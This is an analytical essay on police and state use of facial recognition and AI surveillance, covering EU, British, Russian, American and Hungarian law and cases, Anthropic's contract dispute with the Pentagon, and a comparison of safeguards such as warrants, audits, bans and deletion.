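The biggest gap in the European ban is searches of recorded footage. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, notes in its guide *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* that the Act sets conditions for these retrospective searches but doesn't ban them. The conditions are among the Act's duties for high-risk systems, which an amendment has postponed to December 2027 or later, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. EDRi argues that until a country has updated its law to meet the conditions, such searches are in effect illegal there. They continue in practice, for example in France, where police were identifying rioters from recorded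 footage in October.

The Act also exempts systems used only for national security. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholars, adds that the word "target" is so vague that police may target people who aren't formally suspects. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not police interrogation rooms.

Much therefore depends on national politics. Italy's cabinet approved a decree on police facial recognition on 4 August 2026, after a dispute that divided parliament and the governing parties. The cabinet had changed the text after criticism from the EU, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). Italy had switched on live facial recognition by 1 October, according to McConvey's *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (2026).

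### A cardboard protester in Moscow

In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of this on Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for not giving notice of a one-man demonstration.

In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the rights to privacy and free expression of a protester named Glukhin. The court held that a minor offence by a peaceful protester did not justify a search as intrusive as facial recognition. Glukhin could not prove that police had used the technology. The court inferred it from how quickly they had found him and from the government's failure to deny it, and noted that Russian law did not require police to record such searches. The court's willingness to draw this inference matters outside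 Russia too, because few people can show how police identified them.

The court did not object to facial recognition as such. Its reasoning applies most directly to police who use it against peaceful protesters.

### Britain's court rulings and promised statute

The first British legal challenge to police facial recognition came from Ed Bridges, who said that South Wales Police had scanned his face while he was Christmas shopping in Cardiff and again at a protest. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the force's rules gave officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed to check properly whether the software was biased. But the judges did not consider the scanning itself disproportionate, so other forces could satisfy the ruling by writing better rules.

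The London police's rules for facial recognition cameras survived a High Court challenge on 21 April 2026. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), one claimant was Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker whom officers stopped near London Bridge because the software confused him with his brother. The other was Silkie Carlo, who heads the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The court held that the policy confines the cameras to three uses: crime and missing-person hotspots, protective security, and cases where intelligence suggests a wanted person will be in a particular place.

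The live facial recognition policy defines crime hotspots using a grid of hexagons laid over London. Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that a hexagon qualifies if its crime rate is in the top quarter for its police district. About a quarter of the hexagons in every district therefore qualify, even if crime halves everywhere. The definition makes police decisions predictable, which was the legal question, but doesn't restrict hotspots to a small area.

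The court did not decide whether the scanning was necessary because the claimants did not raise the question. It also dismissed questions about permanent cameras as "speculation", although Croydon's pilot had ended a month earlier and another is about to start on Oxford Street. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

On 4 November the Home Office promised a statute on police use of biometrics. Such use would have to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and a new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force that breaks the rules. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) extends the plan to other public bodies. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the official who oversees police biometrics, welcomed the plan but asked how necessity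 would be measured and whether the watchdog would have enough money. On 17 November he was still waiting for the government to bring the bill to Parliament. Eight days later, members of Parliament opened an inquiry into police technology, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *New inquiry* (2026).

### Carpenter and the data that agencies buy

American investigators obtained 127 days of phone location records for Timothy Carpenter, a robbery suspect, without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 location points, about 100 a day. In June 2018 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that police generally need a warrant for seven days or more of such records.

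The ruling concerns records that the government forces a phone company to hand over. Government lawyers have argued that an agency needs no warrant to buy similar data from a broker, because nobody is forced to provide it. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in January 2021 that it held this view, and that its analysts had searched purchased data for Americans' phone locations five times in two and a half years.

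In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have required a court order for such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it. No later federal law is known to have closed the gap. Montana closed it for state and local agencies in 2025.

### Trust in institutions

Hardly anyone in a democracy proposes importing China's whole surveillance system, so the dispute is about which capabilities a democracy should have, whoever supplies them. Global Voices argues that suspicion of Chinese products merely leads democracies to buy similar tools elsewhere. It says that British police have bought facial recognition that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza.

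One side argues that a country's institutions determine how much harm these systems do, because the harm depends on how officials act on an alert. In a democracy, courts, voters and journalists can punish officials who misuse alerts. On this view, the same software can be dangerous in Xinjiang and acceptable in Croydon. Britain's government broadly agrees. Neil Basu, the former head of the country's counter-terrorism policing, told the Home Office that he trusts the technology because an officer makes the final decision under legal safeguards and independent oversight.

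But courts and voters can't correct what they don't know about. American intelligence surveillance is overseen partly by a court that sits in secret, and in October 2026 two senators were still demanding that the government declassify one of the court's rulings, Crow's Nest reports. Courts can also be slow, as they were for Canadian protesters whose accounts were frozen. Sania and colleagues advise developers to build limits into the software because users often ignore procedures. The argument that institutions can prevent abuse also holds only if those institutions keep working for as long as the equipment and the data exist.

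### What a later government inherits

Opponents of importing such systems argue that a country should judge them by what its worst plausible government could do with them, because cameras and databases last for decades, rules are easy to change, and nobody knows who will govern in the future. Frank Church, the senator who led an investigation of American intelligence agencies, warned in 1975 that their ability to eavesdrop could be turned on Americans and leave them nowhere to hide.

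A small risk at each election adds up. If a country has seven elections in 30 years, and each has a 5 percent chance of producing a government that would abuse the system, the chance of at least one such government is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30 percent. At 2 percent per election, it is about 13 percent. Nobody knows the real figures, and the calculation treats elections as independent of each other, which they aren't.

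A new government can buy cameras within months, but it can't collect last year's movements if nobody recorded them. The usual reply, that an abusive government could simply build its own system, is increasingly true of equipment, because software is cheap and many cameras already exist, but it doesn't apply to past records. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept a careful population register that included each person's religion. The German occupiers used it to help find Jews, and they could hardly have compiled anything as reliable themselves in the time they had.

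The argument would also rule out tax offices and armies if people applied it to everything, since those are dangerous in the wrong hands too. It is strongest against systems that bring small benefits or keep records that would do special harm.

### When watching people was expensive

A third argument is that legislators and judges wrote privacy rules when following one person took a team of officers, so they had no need to forbid following everyone. In a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers "the greatest protections of privacy were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." If AI removes that practical protection, the old rules permit far more surveillance than those who wrote them intended, without anyone having voted for it.

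In 2014, Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated that secretly following a suspect with cars cost $275 an hour, while using a GPS tracker for 28 days cost 36 cents an hour, about 760 times less. Language models may similarly reduce the cost of reading messages. If an analyst earns $30 an hour and reads 500 messages in that time, each message costs 6 cents to read. If a small model can read one for 0.002 cents, ten million messages would cost $600,000 with analysts and $200 with the model.

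Judges disagree about how much this matters. In *Carpenter*, the majority relied partly on how cheap and easy phone tracking is. In London, the High Court rejected the claim that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since the *Bridges* case.

There is also a practical objection, familiar from China, that someone still has to act on what the software finds. This limits detention but does less to limit fear. Page reports that Carlo has stayed away from protests where police use the cameras. She is only one person, and a campaigner, but the cameras deterred her without an arrest.

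### Narrow uses under audit

People who take the fourth position share many of these worries but oppose a general ban. They argue that some uses bring large benefits, that the law can distinguish these from dangerous uses, and that an auditor can check whether police obey the limits. If they are right, a ban would leave some violent people free even though the abuses it prevents could be stopped in other ways. Shabana Mahmood, Britain's home secretary, calls facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching.

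The best evidence for the benefits comes from London, where the cameras led to 962 arrests in a year, with 10 false alerts. Police would have caught some of those people anyway, so the cameras added fewer than 962 arrests. If police would have caught half of them within a few months, the cameras led to 481 extra arrests and 481 earlier ones, which is still a substantial benefit.

Narrow uses of face recognition may not stay narrow. Moscow introduced it in its metro to make paying easier, and Sania and colleagues describe people who had once protested there and later reported being arrested shortly before major holidays, when no protest had begun. Britain has stronger safeguards, but its police have gone from occasional camera vans to permanent cameras within a few years. The EU's exceptions follow the same idea as Britain's policy. The main difference is that a judge or independent authority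 must approve each search in the EU, whereas senior police officers do so in London.

### Hungary and the banned march

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament targeted Budapest Pride by banning assemblies that break its law against showing homosexuality to minors. It also let police use facial recognition for every kind of petty offence, which now included attending a banned assembly. Participants risked fines of up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Police didn't need a watchlist to identify marchers, because Hungary's facial recognition register, set up under a 2015 law, draws on photographs from official documents.

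Police banned that June's march, but by most estimates at least 100,000 people came anyway, far more than in earlier years. In July police said they would not punish participants. Prosecutors later charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, with organising the march.

The law looks incompatible with *Glukhin* because it allowed facial recognition against people at a peaceful event for a minor offence. It is less clear whether the law breaches the AI Act. Rights groups argued that police could upload pictures so quickly that the search would fall under the Act's ban on live searches. A search made the next day would be retrospective and fall outside the ban, although a marcher would receive the same fine.

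Hungary's experience is evidence against the expectation that narrow uses of surveillance will stay narrow. The government needed only an amendment to widen the use of an existing system. The case also fits the argument that a later government may inherit a system and change its purpose, except that in Hungary the sitting government made the change. Staff time was no great obstacle either. At half an hour of paperwork per fine, punishing 100,000 people would have taken 25 officers about a year, and police could never have identified that many people without software.

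Yet institutions did restrain the police to some extent. Fining a crowd of that size would have been politically dangerous less than a year before an election, and in April 2026 voters removed Viktor Orbán's government. But neither the EU nor the courts had prevented the threat of fines, and nobody knows how many people it kept at home. A new parliament can repeal the amendment with one vote, but if it leaves the register as it is, a later parliament can restore the amendment just as easily.

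### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States raised the question of whether a company can set limits that the law does not. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models but prohibited their use, by contract, for lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept that term, and it refused, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In early March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days.

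The Pentagon said it had no interest in the mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. Its main argument was that an elected government should decide how to use a tool within the law, and that a supplier that objects might interfere with a military operation. According to Eastman's (2026) summary of the argument in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the Pentagon need not rely on a company whose restrictions could cause such interference.

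Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that "lawful" was not enough. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, browsing and contacts, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. This applies the argument about cost to the gap in *Carpenter*. The Defense Intelligence Agency's purchases show that the gap exists, but not that the Pentagon planned to watch the whole population. Anthropic also has an interest in its reputation for safety, though it risked losing a large customer by refusing.

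The courts have split. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion two to one, finding "ample support" for the department's view of the risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without evidence of bad motives, and that he had skipped the notice that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

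The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed pro-government panels in three major cases since 2018, but that is a small sample. The appeal concerns the Pentagon's power over suppliers, so even a victory for Anthropic would not decide what surveillance is legal.

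It is uncomfortable for a private company to write the rules on surveillance, because voters can't remove its managers. But if the government can punish a supplier for refusing, it removes one more obstacle to surveillance. A contract is a weak safeguard, since outsiders can't enforce it and the customer can change suppliers. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days, said that its contract bars the deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with bought data, but outsiders can't check compliance in classified work. A law requiring warrants for bought data would bind every supplier, and "any lawful use" would then exclude much of what Anthropic feared.

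### What each safeguard would stop

| Safeguard | What it would stop or limit | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants for searches | Looking up someone's past movements without convincing a judge | Live scanning of everyone, unless the law covers it too |
| Separate databases | A single file with a person's tax, travel and health records | Misuse within one agency |
| Deletion | Reconstructing a critic's past; inheritance by a later government | Tracking that starts today |
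| Limits on purchase | Agencies buying what they would need a warrant to demand | Data that police can get by court order |
| Independent audit | Repeated misuse, and bias that a force has missed | Repression that the law allows |
| Public registers | Systems that nobody outside the police knows about | Systems that are known and harmful |
| Bans on particular uses | The use itself, such as identifying peaceful protesters | Anything just outside the definition |

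Limits on purchase would probably have the most effect in the United States, because they would extend an existing rule to agencies that now avoid it. They would have changed nothing in Hungary, since the state already held the identity photographs. Barring police from searching those photographs would have helped much more there.

Registers are inexpensive but easy to weaken. For example, police in the EU must register live identification systems in a database, but their entries go into a section the public can't read.

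Auditors need honest records and must check enough searches. If one search in 1,000 is abusive, an auditor who checks 100 random searches has only a 10 percent chance of seeing an abusive one, and needs to check about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. If officers' stated reasons are so vague that the auditor recognises only one abuse in ten, that number rises to about 30,000. Software that blocks searches without a case number would help, though officers can invent numbers. Auditors will also find less if a company or ministry can sue them. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025), an article in The Strategist about the research by Ryan and colleagues, calls for governments to protect outside auditors, researchers and journalists from lawsuits and prosecution.

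Bans are the clearest safeguard against kinds of surveillance that would almost always be harmful, such as sorting faces by ethnicity or identifying peaceful protesters. They are easy to explain and don't depend on an official's judgement of what is proportionate. Local governments can impose them too. In October the head of Ulster County, in New York state, barred county agencies from deploying Flock's licence-plate readers, according to Crow's Nest. But a government with a majority can repeal a ban, just as it can repeal a warrant requirement or abolish an auditor.

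Deletion is different because a later government can't undo it. A government that came to power intending to punish its critics would inherit no record of ordinary passers-by from London's cameras, normally 30 days of car journeys from Flock's, and up to half a year of face recognition data from Hong Kong's. But short limits can also destroy evidence of crimes such as rape, which a victim may not report for months. A law could let police keep recordings for a particular investigation with a judge's approval and require them to delete the rest. This would preserve most of the evidence for crimes reported early but not for those reported late.
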